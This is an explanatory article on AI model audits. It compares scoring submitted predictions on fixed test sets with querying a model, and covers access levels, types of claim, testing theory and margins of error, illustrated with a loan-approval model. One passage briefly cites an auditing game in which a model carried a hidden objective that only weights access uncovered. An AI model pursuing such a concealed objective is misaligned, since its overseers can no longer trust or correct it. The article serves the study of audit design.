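# Fixed-test-set evaluation and inference-access evaluation: what each can verify about a model's behaviour

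## The two kinds of evaluation and the access each needs

An audit of an AI model is a structured check of whether it meets a stated requirement, such as a minimum accuracy or equal treatment of two groups of people. The auditor carries out the audit and signs the finding, and the provider is the organisation that holds and runs the model. Auditors generally want to see more of a model than providers want to show. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes the providers' reluctance to trade secrets and privacy. How much access an auditor gets depends partly on law and partly on bargaining.

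Auditors collect evidence about a model's behaviour in two main ways. In a fixed-test-set evaluation, the auditor scores the model's predictions on a set of labelled examples, chosen before the evaluation and left unchanged during it. The auditor can do this without direct access to the model. The other kind of evaluation requires inference access, which is the ability to have the model run on inputs the auditor supplies and to read the outputs. Each input, together with its output, is a query. With queries, the auditor can test inputs that nobody thought of when the test set was put together.

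### Models, labelled examples and target populations

For most auditing purposes a model is a function: an input goes in and an output comes out. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, write the model as M and add a second function, φ, which takes an input together with the model's output and assigns a score. The quantity an auditor works with is the combination of the two:

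f(x) = φ(x, M(x))

For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, φ can simply be 1 if the output matches the right answer and 0 otherwise. For a language model, φ may be a human reader who judges whether a reply is harmful. Careful readers sometimes disagree, and Couteau and colleagues single out safety, ethics and cultural appropriateness as areas where people dispute whether a correct answer exists.

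Suppose a lender uses a model to decide loan applications. The input is an application, which includes details such as the applicant's income, existing debts and the sum requested. The output is 1 for "approve" or 0 for "refuse". The lender also has 1,000 past applications for which it knows whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. Each is a labelled example, meaning an input paired with the answer the auditor will treat as correct. "Approve" counts as correct if the borrower repaid, and "refuse" if the borrower defaulted.

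The claim being audited, however, is about a target population, meaning the inputs the claim covers and how often each occurs. This is written as a probability distribution, D. For the lender, D might be next year's applications rather than the 1,000 old files. The relevant accuracy is the average of f(x) when x is drawn from D. An auditor can only estimate it, since next year's applications do not exist yet. The old files are also an imperfect substitute because they reflect past economic conditions and leave out applicants the lender rejected, who never had a loan to repay.

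Couteau and colleagues treat drawing inputs from D as a separate activity from running the model on those inputs and scoring the results. One can take far more time or effort than the other. A lender waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, while running the model on the finished file takes a fraction of a second. For a chatbot, scoring may take more effort than drawing inputs, because prompts are easy to generate but judging the replies requires extensive work by experts.

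The analysis also assumes that the test data is collected after training and that the provider does not change the model during the evaluation, so the provider has no opportunity to fit the model to the test. The lender's archive may well violate the first condition, since a lender would train a loan model on past applications with known outcomes.

Accuracy is only one thing to measure. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Goyal and colleagues define it for a classifier as the absolute difference between the average predictions for the two groups. With A marking which group an applicant belongs to, this is:

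gap = | E[M(x) given A = 1] − E[M(x) given A = 0] |

If 600 of the 1,000 applications come from men and 400 from women, and the model approves 420 of the men and 240 of the women, the approval rates are 70% and 60%, so the gap on these files is 10 percentage points. An auditor can calculate this gap from the decisions and group membership alone, but also needs the repayment record to measure accuracy. Goyal and colleagues note that no single query can reveal such a gap, because it is a difference between averages.

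### Fixed inputs and control of the run

Evaluations differ in whether the auditor fixed the inputs before the evaluation began and in who runs the model. These are separate questions, so whether an evaluation uses a fixed test set or queries does not determine whether the auditor has access to the model. In practice, the answers combine into three arrangements.

| Arrangement | When the auditor settles the inputs | Who runs the model | What the auditor receives | Model access needed |
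|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted predictions | Before the evaluation | The provider, out of the auditor's sight | A file of predictions | None |
| Hosted run | Before the evaluation | The auditor, or a host whom both sides trust | Outputs recorded during the run itself | Inference access for the length of the run |
| Adaptive querying | During the evaluation, in the light of earlier answers | The provider's servers at the auditor's request, or the auditor's own machine | An output after each query | Inference access that stays open |

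Under submitted predictions, the auditor sends the lender the 1,000 applications without the outcomes, and the lender returns a decision on each. The auditor can score these decisions exactly, but cannot tell from them whether they came from the deployed model, a more lenient version of it, or a clerk.

In a hosted run, the lender hands over a working program, and the auditor or the trusted host runs it on the applications. This shows that the decisions come from that program. Establishing whether the lender uses the same program on real customers requires separate checks.

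Adaptive querying lets an auditor follow up on a particular decision. If the model refuses an applicant who looks sound on paper, the auditor can resubmit the application with only the postcode changed, then with only the applicant's sex changed, and see whether either change reverses the decision. A fixed test set contains such closely matched cases only if someone planned them in advance. Inference access allows adaptive querying but doesn't require it. An auditor who sends a fixed list of inputs through the same interface is still running a fixed-test-set evaluation.

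Queries cost money and providers may limit them, so researchers have looked for ways to choose them well. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which studies the fairness of black-box language models, compares auditing strategies by how many queries each needs to bring its average error over 20 runs below a chosen threshold.

Some methods fall between these two kinds of evaluation. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes that the provider build a pool of candidate inputs and that the auditor choose which of them to submit. An outsider who can make enough queries can reconstruct a model, and the pool lets the provider limit that risk while leaving the auditor some choice. The pool should be informative about the property under audit, but a provider such as a lender that knows where its model treats people badly is best placed to leave those cases out.

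### Two test programmes at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has for years run large public tests of speaker recognition and face recognition. Both use fixed test sets, but they differ in who runs the model.

NIST has evaluated speaker recognition since 1996. The latest round took place in 2024, according to Odyssey 2026's *NIST SRE24 Deeper Analysis* (2026), a call for papers offering further analysis of its results. The task is to determine whether a particular person is present in a recording, given earlier samples of that person. Under its evaluation plan (NIST, 2024), the agency sends participants the test data but withholds the answer keys. Participants process the data on their own computers and return their systems' output for scoring. For each trial, the output is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the recording fits the hypothesis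 that the person is present than the hypothesis that they are absent.

NIST then relies largely on the participants' word. They agree to treat each trial separately, without using information from other test recordings, and not to listen to the recordings or transcribe them by hand. They must also describe their systems in a written report. NIST threatens to exclude teams that break the rules from future rounds, which is a real sanction in a small research field. Still, it cannot tell from a file of scores whether an engineer listened to the recordings. This is probably good enough for a research exercise that helps teams compare ideas, but it would be weak support for a finding against a company with money at stake.

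NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) covers 203 prototype face recognition algorithms from 51 commercial developers and one university. Developers submitted compiled libraries, which are finished programs whose inner workings a user cannot easily read, and NIST ran them on its own computers. The main dataset held 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. NIST withholds such images from developers so that they can neither train nor test on them.

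NIST conceded that one of the four datasets, unlike the others, was not truly sequestered. It consisted of 2.5 million press and amateur photographs from the internet. Developers did not know which photographs it contained, but because the photographs were public, a developer could have trained on some of them unknowingly.

Several other rules strengthen the hosted run. NIST does no training, and the model stays fixed during the tests. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, explain that the software may not adapt to the data it receives or contact any server. If NIST catches a program trying to do so, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes the reports. Before the real test, NIST runs the software on separate images to confirm that its outputs are identical to those at the developer's site. Published scores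 reveal some information about the hidden test images. Developers may ordinarily submit only once every four months, in part because NIST wants to slow how quickly they can tune their products to the test data.

To submit software to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), developers wrapped it in a published programming interface, ran it through a validation package, encrypted and signed the result, and sent NIST a download link. Since 2019, NIST has split the old programme into one for face recognition (FRTE) and one for face analysis (FATE), with submission procedures unchanged, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* page. Developers continue to submit new entries, including the first from Iris ID, reported in Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

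NIST can therefore make different claims under the two programmes. For speaker recognition, it can state that the scores a team submitted had a certain error rate against the hidden key. For face recognition, it can state that a particular piece of a developer's software made certain errors on certain images. The second claim is stronger, but it is still about a prototype, and a police force may have bought a different version. Because NIST holds the face recognition software, it could in principle also run new images to follow up a strange result, which it can't do with a file of speaker scores.

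### Levels of access

Hosting a model does not necessarily let an auditor inspect it. NIST ran the face recognition programs on its own machines but still described the exercise as a black-box test, because the compiled libraries hid how the algorithms worked.

The usual vocabulary for how much an auditor can see comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to AI and added two categories, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box". Describing each level of access requires a few more terms. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes while turning a particular input into an output. Gradients measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. An auditor at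 each level would receive roughly the following.

| Level | From the lender | From the provider of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A login or a sealed program, and a decision for each application | An account, and the final text for each prompt |
| Grey-box | The decision and the score behind it, such as 0.62 | The text and the probabilities behind each word, perhaps some activations |
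| De facto white-box | A session in which the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy it | The same, including gradients and fine-tuning |
| White-box | The model file | The weights, with freedom to inspect, run and retrain the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training applications, source code, documentation, internal test results | Training data, source code, documentation, internal evaluations |

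Outside-the-box access provides a separate kind of evidence, about how the provider built and deployed the model, so it does not belong anywhere on the scale. An auditor with every document but no other access cannot run even a test set, which Casper and colleagues' summary lists among the techniques that require queries. That classification is right for an auditor who wants to run the test, but it leaves out the speaker recognition arrangement, in which the examiner scores predictions without any access to the model. The scale therefore needs a level below black-box access.

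An audit with grey-box access can need far fewer samples than one with black-box access. A decision such as "refuse" shows only which side of a threshold an application falls on, whereas a score also shows how far it is from the threshold. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) compares audits that use a classifier's decisions alone, its scores, or its logits, the raw numbers from which it computes its scores. For one model, the average number of samples fell from 2,349 with decisions alone to 708 with logits. On an easier dataset, the figures for the same type of model were 191 with decisions, 94 with scores and 77 with logits. However, the audits based on scores and logits test a proxy for the gap in decisions, so part of the reduction comes from measuring something slightly different. A lender could have similar average scores for two groups and still approve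 them at different rates, depending on where the scores fall around the threshold.

Many levels of access lie between logits and the complete weights. Goyal and colleagues number the levels, starting with the output alone, then the logits, then the activations of the model's last hidden layer, and so on back to the first. The benefit of access to those inner layers depends on the claim being audited.

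An auditor should also establish what the interface gives access to. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, distinguishes a model, the trained artefact, from a system, which is the model built into an application with its data pipelines and safety filters. Black-box queries normally reach the system. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access does not let an auditor study the two separately. The lender's interface may likewise combine a model with hand-written rules, such as an automatic refusal below a certain income. Testing the combination is right for a claim about how the lender treats applicants, but not for a claim about the model itself.

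The access labels do not have settled definitions. Hurel and colleagues use three levels, AL1 to AL3, which correspond to black-, grey- and white-box access. Their grey-box evaluator of a language model may receive logits, the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) and the raw chain of thought (the text the model produces before its final answer). The evaluator may also fine-tune the model, which Casper and colleagues reserve for de facto white-box access and above. Hurel and colleagues count full training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as "outside-the-box" access. Two auditors could therefore both report "grey-box access" when one had fine-tuned the model and the other had only seen its logits. Casper and colleagues argue that readers cannot properly interpret an audit's results without knowing the auditor's access and methods.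 A list of what the provider gave the auditor is more useful for this than the name of an access level.

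## Stating the claim and finding the access it requires

An auditor who negotiates access before settling the claim may win access the audit does not need, or accept access that cannot support the finding. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit and found that the most useful resource depended on the question. For estimating a fairness gap, more queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access to the model. Access to the model's inner layers mattered more for detecting a language model's lies, or for catching a provider that passed off the response to one input as the response to another. So the auditor starts by writing down the claim in a form that shows which outputs would make it false.

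### Writing a claim that can fail

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat a requirement as a function, g, that takes a whole model and returns a number. The model M complies if

g(M) ≤ 0

If a regulator tolerates a demographic parity gap of at most 5 percentage points, g(M) is the gap minus 0.05. The lender's model approved 70% of the men and 60% of the women in the 1,000 files, so on those files g(M) is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, and the model fails. The claim "the model is fair" can be tested this way only after somebody chooses a measure, a limit and the inputs that count.

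A claim about a model's error rate can be true overall but false within a group. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) describes a loan classifier that gets 99% of the majority right and refuses everyone in a low-income minority. The minority makes up 10% of applicants, and 40% of its members would repay, so the overall error is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. The claim "at most 5% of decisions are wrong" is therefore true, but "at most 5% of decisions are wrong in each group" is false, because the error rate in the minority is 40%. An evaluator can check both claims with the same file of predictions if each applicant's group was recorded.

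A claim also needs a rule for inconclusive evidence. Cen and Alur take one from statistics, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the auditor presumes that the model complies, weak evidence favours the provider, who then has little reason to hand over more, whereas a presumption of non-compliance requires the provider to produce the evidence.

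New York City's Local Law 144 illustrates the problem with leaving the presumption unspecified. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, and the city's rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant". As Cen and Alur point out, data can significantly contradict a presumption but can never significantly confirm it. If the auditor presumes compliance and the tool complies, no amount of data will produce the significant result the rules seem to require. An auditor can avoid this problem by building the presumption into the claim, for instance by promising to report a gap below 5 points only if the data rule out a gap of 5 points or more.

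### Six types of claim

For choosing access, the main thing is which inputs a claim covers. The lender's auditor might face any of these:

- The score on these items. "The model decides at least 850 of these 1,000 applications correctly." A count of 849 makes this false.
- An average over a population. "Among next year's applicants, approval rates for men and women will differ by at most 5 points." No single decision contradicts this, only the two rates.
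- The existence of a failure. "The model refuses at least one applicant who meets the lender's published criteria." One such refusal proves it. Disproving it would take a correct decision on every qualifying application.
- The effect of changing one feature of an input. "Changing only the sex on this application does not change the decision." Two outputs settle the matter.
- The absence of any failure. "The model never refuses an applicant who meets the published criteria." One refusal makes this false.
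- The reason for a behaviour. "The model refused this applicant because of her postcode", or "the lender designed the model to keep out people from that district".

Cen and Alur's own examples show how easily these run together. One of them limits the maximum loss over a set of inputs, where the loss might be how toxic a chatbot's reply is. That is a claim of absence, since a single vile reply in a billion breaks it while hardly moving the average. Another requires that similar people receive similar treatment, for every possible pair of people:

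D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here d measures how far apart two applicants are, D measures how far apart their outcomes are, and L is a constant. If d counts two applications that differ only in sex as identical, the right-hand side is zero and the decisions must match. The formula covers every possible pair, so it combines a claim about changing one feature with a claim of absence, namely that no pair violates it. An auditor who means something narrower should say so. For example, "sex makes no difference to this application" can be checked with two outputs, and "sex changes the decision for at most 1% of applicants" is a claim about an average over pairs.

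### Two loan models that agree on every file

Suppose the lender uses one of two models. The single-threshold model approves anyone with an income of at least £30,000. The two-threshold model approves men with an income of at least £30,000 but requires women to have at least £32,000. By chance, none of the 400 women in the 1,000 files has an income of at least £30,000 but below £32,000.

The two models then make the same decision on every file, approving the same 420 men and 240 women. They have the same accuracy and the same 10-point gap in approval rates, although only one takes sex into account.

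No cleverer statistic will separate them. Whatever the auditor calculates from the test set is some function T of the 1,000 decisions and the 1,000 known outcomes:

T(M(x₁), …, M(x₁₀₀₀), y₁, …, y₁₀₀₀)

The two models make the same decisions, and the outcomes do not depend on the model, so T has the same value for both. This holds for every possible T and any amount of computing power. Collecting scores instead of decisions would not help, because two models can also give equal scores on 1,000 files and differ elsewhere.

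Suppose the auditor can now submit two applications with an income of £31,000, identical except that one is marked as a man's and the other as a woman's. The single-threshold model approves both, while the two-threshold model approves the man's and refuses the woman's. The auditor can therefore tell the two models apart with one pair of queries, which no scoring of the files could achieve.

The pair reveals the difference only if the applicants' income falls between the thresholds for men and women. At £50,000, both models approve both applicants. An auditor who suspects an income threshold can search for it by repeatedly halving the range. Seven queries narrow a threshold somewhere between zero and £100,000 to a band less than £800 wide. Seven queries marked as a man's and seven marked as a woman's would reveal the £2,000 difference, if income is the only other factor. Because the search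 depends on earlier answers, the auditor could not have listed the inputs beforehand.

A larger test set is more likely to include a woman in the critical band. If one applicant in a thousand is such a woman, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of including none, while a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly include at least one. But the larger sample shows only that a woman on £31,000 was refused. Real applications contain dozens of details, and the men approved on £31,000 will differ from her in some of them. To isolate the effect of sex, the auditor needs her application with only the sex changed, and random sampling is very unlikely to supply it.

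The argument applies to any model and any fixed set that leaves out at least one input. Reversing the model's output on an input outside the set produces a second model with identical predictions on the set. Predictions on a fixed set can therefore verify only claims about the inputs in it, unless the auditor drew the set at random from the target population. In that case, the auditor can also estimate averages over that population, with a margin of error, because a difference between two models that is too rare to show up in a large random sample is also too rare to change the average much. For example, the two loan models' approval rates for women differ only by the share of women in the band.

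An auditor can also plan matched pairs in advance by sending the provider 2,000 applications, made up of the original 1,000 and a copy of each with the sex changed. The model's outputs on this list then show whether changing the sex changed its decision on any of those applications. The model still has to be run on the copies, since no log of past decisions will contain them. Under the New York rules, employers must use historical data if they have enough of it, and may use other test data only if they don't. Historical data can be used to calculate the selection rates and ratios the rules require, but these are averages, and the data provides little evidence of what would have happened to the same candidate with one detail changed.

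### Outcome indistinguishability

The two loan models show that a fixed test set lacks some information. Theoretical computer scientists have asked whether access still matters for an auditor with plenty of data but limited computing time. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies predictors, which are models that give each individual a probability of some outcome, such as surviving for five years after a cancer diagnosis. The tester might be a medical board that inspects patients' files.

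The board receives a patient's file with an outcome attached. The outcome is either what really happened or the result of a coin toss weighted by the predictor's probability for that patient. The board applies some test to the file and answers 1 or 0. If A is the test, the predictor passes when

| Pr[A = 1 on real outcomes] − Pr[A = 1 on simulated outcomes] | ≤ ε

for every test in a chosen family. In other words, none of these tests can tell the predictor's version of events from the real one, except by a small margin ε.

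Hu and colleagues' loan example shows how a predictor fails. Suppose the test outputs 1 when the applicant belongs to the minority and repaid. In real data, it outputs 1 for 10% × 40% = 4% of applicants. Refusing every minority applicant amounts to predicting that none of them repay, so in simulated data the test never outputs 1. The two rates differ by 0.04, so the predictor fails for any ε below 0.04.

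Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access for the tester:

- With no access, the tester sees the individual and the outcome, and learns about the predictor only through the simulated outcomes.
- With sample access, the tester also sees the predictor's probability for that individual.
- With oracle access, the tester can ask for the predictor's probability for any other individual as well.
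- With code access, the tester has the full description of the program that computes the predictions.

Sample access resembles a file of past predictions matched with outcomes. Oracle access is inference access to a model whose output is a probability.

At the two lower levels, passing is closely equivalent to having properties known from fairness research. With no access, the predictor's average probability must roughly match the real rate in each of many groups. With sample access, the match must also hold among members of a group who receive the same prediction. For example, about 70% of the group members given a 70% chance should have the outcome.

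The computation a predictor needs to pass depends on the level of access. Dwork and colleagues measure it by circuit size, the number of elementary operations in the circuit. Against sample-access tests of size s, a predictor of size proportional to s/ε² can always pass, however complicated the real world is. If the tests may also make q queries, the size that guarantees a pass rises to s · q^O(1/ε²), where the exponent grows in proportion to 1/ε². For code access, that size is larger still, doubly exponential in a similar quantity.

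These are upper limits, so a better construction might lower them. For oracle access, Dwork and colleagues show that no construction could lower them by much if a standard counting problem is as hard as computer scientists believe. The problem is to count the groups of k people in a network who all know one another. Under that assumption, there are artificial worlds in which no fast predictor passes a certain family of quick tests with oracle access. Some fast predictor still passes all the sample-access tests of the same size, so querying a predictor can reveal flaws that its past predictions cannot.

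In the proof, the tester uses the predictor's answers to easy questions to check its answers to hard ones. Suppose the outcomes encode how many groups of four mutual acquaintances a network contains. Counting them directly would take the tester too long. But every group of four that includes a given person is that person plus a group of three among their acquaintances. So the tester can ask the predictor to count the groups of three among each person's acquaintances, then add up the answers and divide by four, because each group of four is counted once for every member. The tester can then use counts of groups of four to check counts of groups of five, and so on. A predictor that passes at every size must be able to do the hardest count. The full construction turns the counts into yes-or-no outcomes and allows for occasional wrong answers.

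Dwork and colleagues also show that oracle access gives a tester no advantage over a suitable family of sample-access tests if the tester makes all its queries before seeing the individual and keeps only a fixed-length summary. Oracle access helps when the tester can tailor queries to the case, for example by resubmitting a refused applicant's file with one detail changed. An auditor who gets a single session with the model before any complaints arrive could miss much of this benefit.

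*Outcome Indistinguishability* presents its hardness result as scientific grounds for giving auditors query access as well as historical predictions. The result supports that argument, but it is far from a general theorem about audits. It depends on an assumption about the computational difficulty of counting, and the worlds in which it holds were built for the proof. It doesn't give the number of queries an ordinary audit would need. Nor does it show that reading the code catches more than querying, since the larger figure for code access is only an upper limit. The tests also check whether probabilities match outcomes, and a lender could predict repayment very well while unlawfully using applicants' sex. Even a predictor that passes with code access may be far from the true probabilities, because the guarantee covers only tests within a limited amount of computation. For the lender's auditor,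 the two loan models make the stronger case for query access because they need no assumption about computing power.

### Random examples and chosen queries

Property testing, another branch of theory, counts how many outputs of an unknown function a tester needs to decide whether the function has some property. The tester must accept with probability at least 2/3 if the function has the property, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if the function is "far" from having it. A function is far if it differs from every function with the property on at least a share ε of inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs.

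*Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) compares three ways of getting outputs. In passive testing, the tester receives outputs on random inputs. In active testing, the tester draws a large pool of random inputs and chooses which ones to get outputs for. In the standard model, the tester may get the output for any input, including one it invents.

Balcan and colleagues developed active testing because invented inputs are often useless in machine learning. A researcher can pay for a medical test on a real patient, but cannot find out whether the patient would still be ill at a different age. An auditor can use invented inputs to check a claim about a model's outputs, because the model will return an output for an invented loan applicant. They don't help with a claim about accuracy, because nobody knows whether an invented applicant would have repaid.

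Choosing inputs can greatly reduce the number of queries a tester needs. Suppose a model looks at one number between 0 and 1, such as the applicant's rank by income, and the claim is that it approves applicants in at most d separate bands. The tester compares pairs of nearby ranks. If the claim is true, decisions change only at the edges of bands, of which there are at most 2d, so two ranks chosen at random within a distance δ of each other receive different decisions at most dδ of the time. Balcan and colleagues prove a rough converse. If δ is small enough, a model whose decisions differ about that rarely must be close to some rule with d bands.

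Their tester sets δ = ε²/(32d), so the rate it has to estimate, dδ = ε²/32, does not depend on d. It therefore needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ decisions, regardless of the number of bands. With a pool, it can pick out close pairs before requesting any decisions. A passive tester has to get a decision on every input it draws until some pairs happen to be that close, which takes on the order of √d decisions.

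For other properties, choosing inputs from a pool gains nothing. Suppose the claim is that a model's decision copies one of n yes-or-no fields, and the tester does not know which. With 1,024 fields and five random applications, each of the 32 possible yes-or-no patterns appears in about 32 fields. Whatever five decisions the model makes, about 32 fields will match them, so the tester cannot tell a one-field model from coin tosses. Balcan and colleagues prove that for large n this holds for every choice of fewer than ½ log₂ n applications from the pool. Active testing needs on the order of log n decisions, which is also enough for passive testing and even for identifying the field. If the tester can invent inputs freely, a fixed number of decisions is enough, however large n is.

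Alon, Hod and Weinstein (2013), in *On Active and Passive Testing*, found a much wider gap for parity functions, which report whether an odd number of certain fields are "yes". Given two inputs, the tester can build a third with a "yes" in each field where exactly one of the two has a "yes". For a parity function, the output on the third input follows from the outputs on the other two, so each check takes three queries, and a constant number of checks is enough. Random inputs hardly ever include such a combination until there are about n of them. The table gives these results for a fixed ε, where "constant" means that the number does not grow with n or d.

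| Property of the model | Any input | Chosen from a random pool | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves in at most d bands of one number | Constant | Constant | Order √d |
| Copies one of n yes-or-no fields | Constant | Order log n | Order log n |
| Compares a weighted sum of n numbers with a threshold | Constant | Between about n^(1/3) and √n | About √n |
| Computes the parity of some of n yes-or-no fields | Constant | Order n / log n | About n |

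The weighted sum is closest to lending practice, since a traditional credit scorecard adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. Balcan and colleagues' figures for it omit logarithmic factors and assume that the n numbers are independent and follow a bell curve, which incomes and debts do not.

These results bear on the compromise in which a provider builds a pool of inputs and the auditor chooses among them. Even a large, truly random pool can be much weaker than free choice, and a provider's pool need not be random. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) applies the theory to a property auditors care about, studying how few queries are needed to estimate a demographic parity gap. It also sets the harder target of an estimate that can withstand changes the provider makes to the model after the audit.

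Property testing can also miss violations that affect few people, because a tester only has to reject models that are "far" from having the property. The two-threshold loan model differs from the single-threshold model only for women in a narrow income band. If they make up 0.1% of applicants and ε is 1%, the tester need not reject the claim that the model ignores sex. A pass means that the model is probably close to having the property across the population, but it doesn't show that the model ignores sex for a particular woman earning £31,000.

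### The least access for each claim

Submitted predictions can be enough to verify a claim about a score or an average. An average also needs a representative sample, and selecting queries for efficiency can make the sample unrepresentative. *Audit Me If You Can* describes a method that favours inputs near the model's decision boundary, which can speed up an estimate but can also bias it by concentrating on a narrow region. When judging outputs takes a lot of work, *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* offers a way for the provider to evaluate the many records needed to support an average while the auditor checks far fewer.

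Showing that a failure never occurs demands far more than showing that one does. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that a deterministic procedure that can only query the model must try all N inputs before it can correctly certify that none of them fails. After N − 1 clean answers, the remaining input could still be the one failure, which is the two-models argument applied to queries. An auditor might be able to test all 4,096 possible inputs to a form with twelve tick-boxes, but not every input to a chatbot. The alternative is to prove the claim mathematically from the model's weights, which requires full model access and may still be infeasible.

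A claim about why a model did something often needs to be restated before an auditor can choose the access needed to check it. "The model refused her because of her postcode" may mean only that it would have approved her at another address, which an auditor can check with two queries. If it means that a certain calculation inside the model produced the refusal, the auditor has to examine that calculation. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with access to the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

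A developer's intention is even harder to establish from the model. Two lenders could own identical models even if one chose to use postcodes because they predict default and the other because they keep out a minority. Evidence of the difference would have to come from records and people. Cen and Alur note that much of US law considers intent, and that a black-box audit cannot reveal it. Their example is Facebook, which around 2017 ranked posts using an objective that gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes", and so amplified emotional content. Access to the training procedure would have shown an auditor that choice directly.

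Documents alone rarely establish how a finished model behaves because, as Cen and Alur stress, the same training data can produce many different models. They conclude that every meaningful audit needs at least black-box access. That is too strict for claims about scores and averages, which an auditor can calculate from submitted predictions, but it is sound advice for most of the other claims. The table assumes that the outputs come from the model named in the claim.

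| Claim | Least access that can support it | What the auditor also needs |
|---|---|---|
| The score on these items | None; submitted predictions are enough | A correct answer for each item, if the score is accuracy |
| An average over a population | None; submitted predictions are enough | Items drawn at random from that population, and a margin of error |
| The existence of a failure | None if a submitted prediction already shows one; otherwise inference access | A clear definition of failure |
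| The effect of changing one feature | Inference access, or submitted predictions if the fixed list already contains the matched pair | Two inputs that differ in nothing else |
| The absence of any failure | Inference access if the auditor can try every input; otherwise full model access | With full model access, a proof that covers every input |
| The reason for a behaviour | Full model access for the mechanism; outside-the-box access for the developer's intention | Experiments on the model's internals, or records of how and why the developer built it |

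## Scoring predictions on a fixed test set

Submitted predictions can support a claim about an average only if the items are a fair sample of the population and the provider has had no chance to fit the model to them. An auditor can secure both by working in this order:

1. Define the population. For the lender, this might be every application it receives in the first half of 2027, each counted once.
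2. Draw a fresh random sample from that population and label each item without looking at the model's answers.
3. Keep the sample secret from the provider.
4. Have the provider fix the model, so that nobody can alter it after seeing the items.
5. Send the inputs without their labels and collect a prediction for every one. A missing prediction counts as an error, or else the provider could leave out the hard cases.
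6. Score the predictions by a rule written down beforehand.
7. Attach an interval showing how far the score may lie from the true average.

The third step is awkward when the claim is about accuracy, because the lender knows who repaid before the auditor does. In that case the auditor can have the lender freeze the model now, record its decisions on this month's applications, and score them once the loans have ended. Nobody knows the labels when the model makes its decisions, but the auditor has to wait several years for the results.

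### The margin of error

Suppose the model gets 950 of 1,000 items right. Its accuracy on those items is exactly 95%, but its accuracy over the population could be a little higher or lower, because another random sample would have contained different items. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two can be. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the version for several models at once. For one model and n items it is

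Pr( |sample accuracy − true accuracy| > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.043 for 1,000 items. The auditor can report 95% plus or minus 4.3 percentage points, and intervals calculated this way will exclude the true value at most one time in twenty.

Statisticians more often use the normal approximation, in which p is the sample accuracy:

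ε = 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

This gives plus or minus 1.4 points for the same result. The two margins differ because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sample size and any true accuracy, including 50%, where scores vary most from sample to sample. The normal formula accounts for scores varying much less at 95% accuracy, but it relies on an approximation that fails for small samples and for scores near 100%.

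| Items scored | Margin by Hoeffding's inequality | Margin by the normal approximation, at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±19.2 points | ±6.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±1.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±0.4 points |

Using ten times as many items shrinks either margin by a factor of only about three. The row for 50 items matters when a claim covers subgroups. If 50 of the 1,000 applicants belong to a small minority and the model gets 48 of them right, the normal formula gives a range from 91% to 101%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives roughly 86% to 99.5%. If the model got all 50 right, the normal formula would give a margin of zero, although the true accuracy could still be 93%.

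To reduce the normal margin to 2 points at 95% accuracy, the auditor needs about 460 members of the group. If the group makes up 5% of applicants, a simple random sample would need over 9,000 files to include that many. Sampling the group separately requires fewer files, and the auditor can then reweight the results to calculate the overall average.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a bound built from the binomial distribution. It keeps the guarantee of Hoeffding's bound and can be about twice as tight when accuracy is far from 50%. For 950 correct answers out of 1,000, it gives a range from about 92.9% to 96.7%.

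A gap between two groups has a wider margin than either group's rate, because both rates are uncertain. For the lender's 10-point gap, measured on 600 men and 400 women, the normal margin is 6 points, so the gap in the population could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16 points. The files therefore don't establish that the model breaks a 5-point limit among applicants generally. With 10,000 files in the same proportions, the margin would be about 2 points, and a 10-point gap would be enough to establish it.

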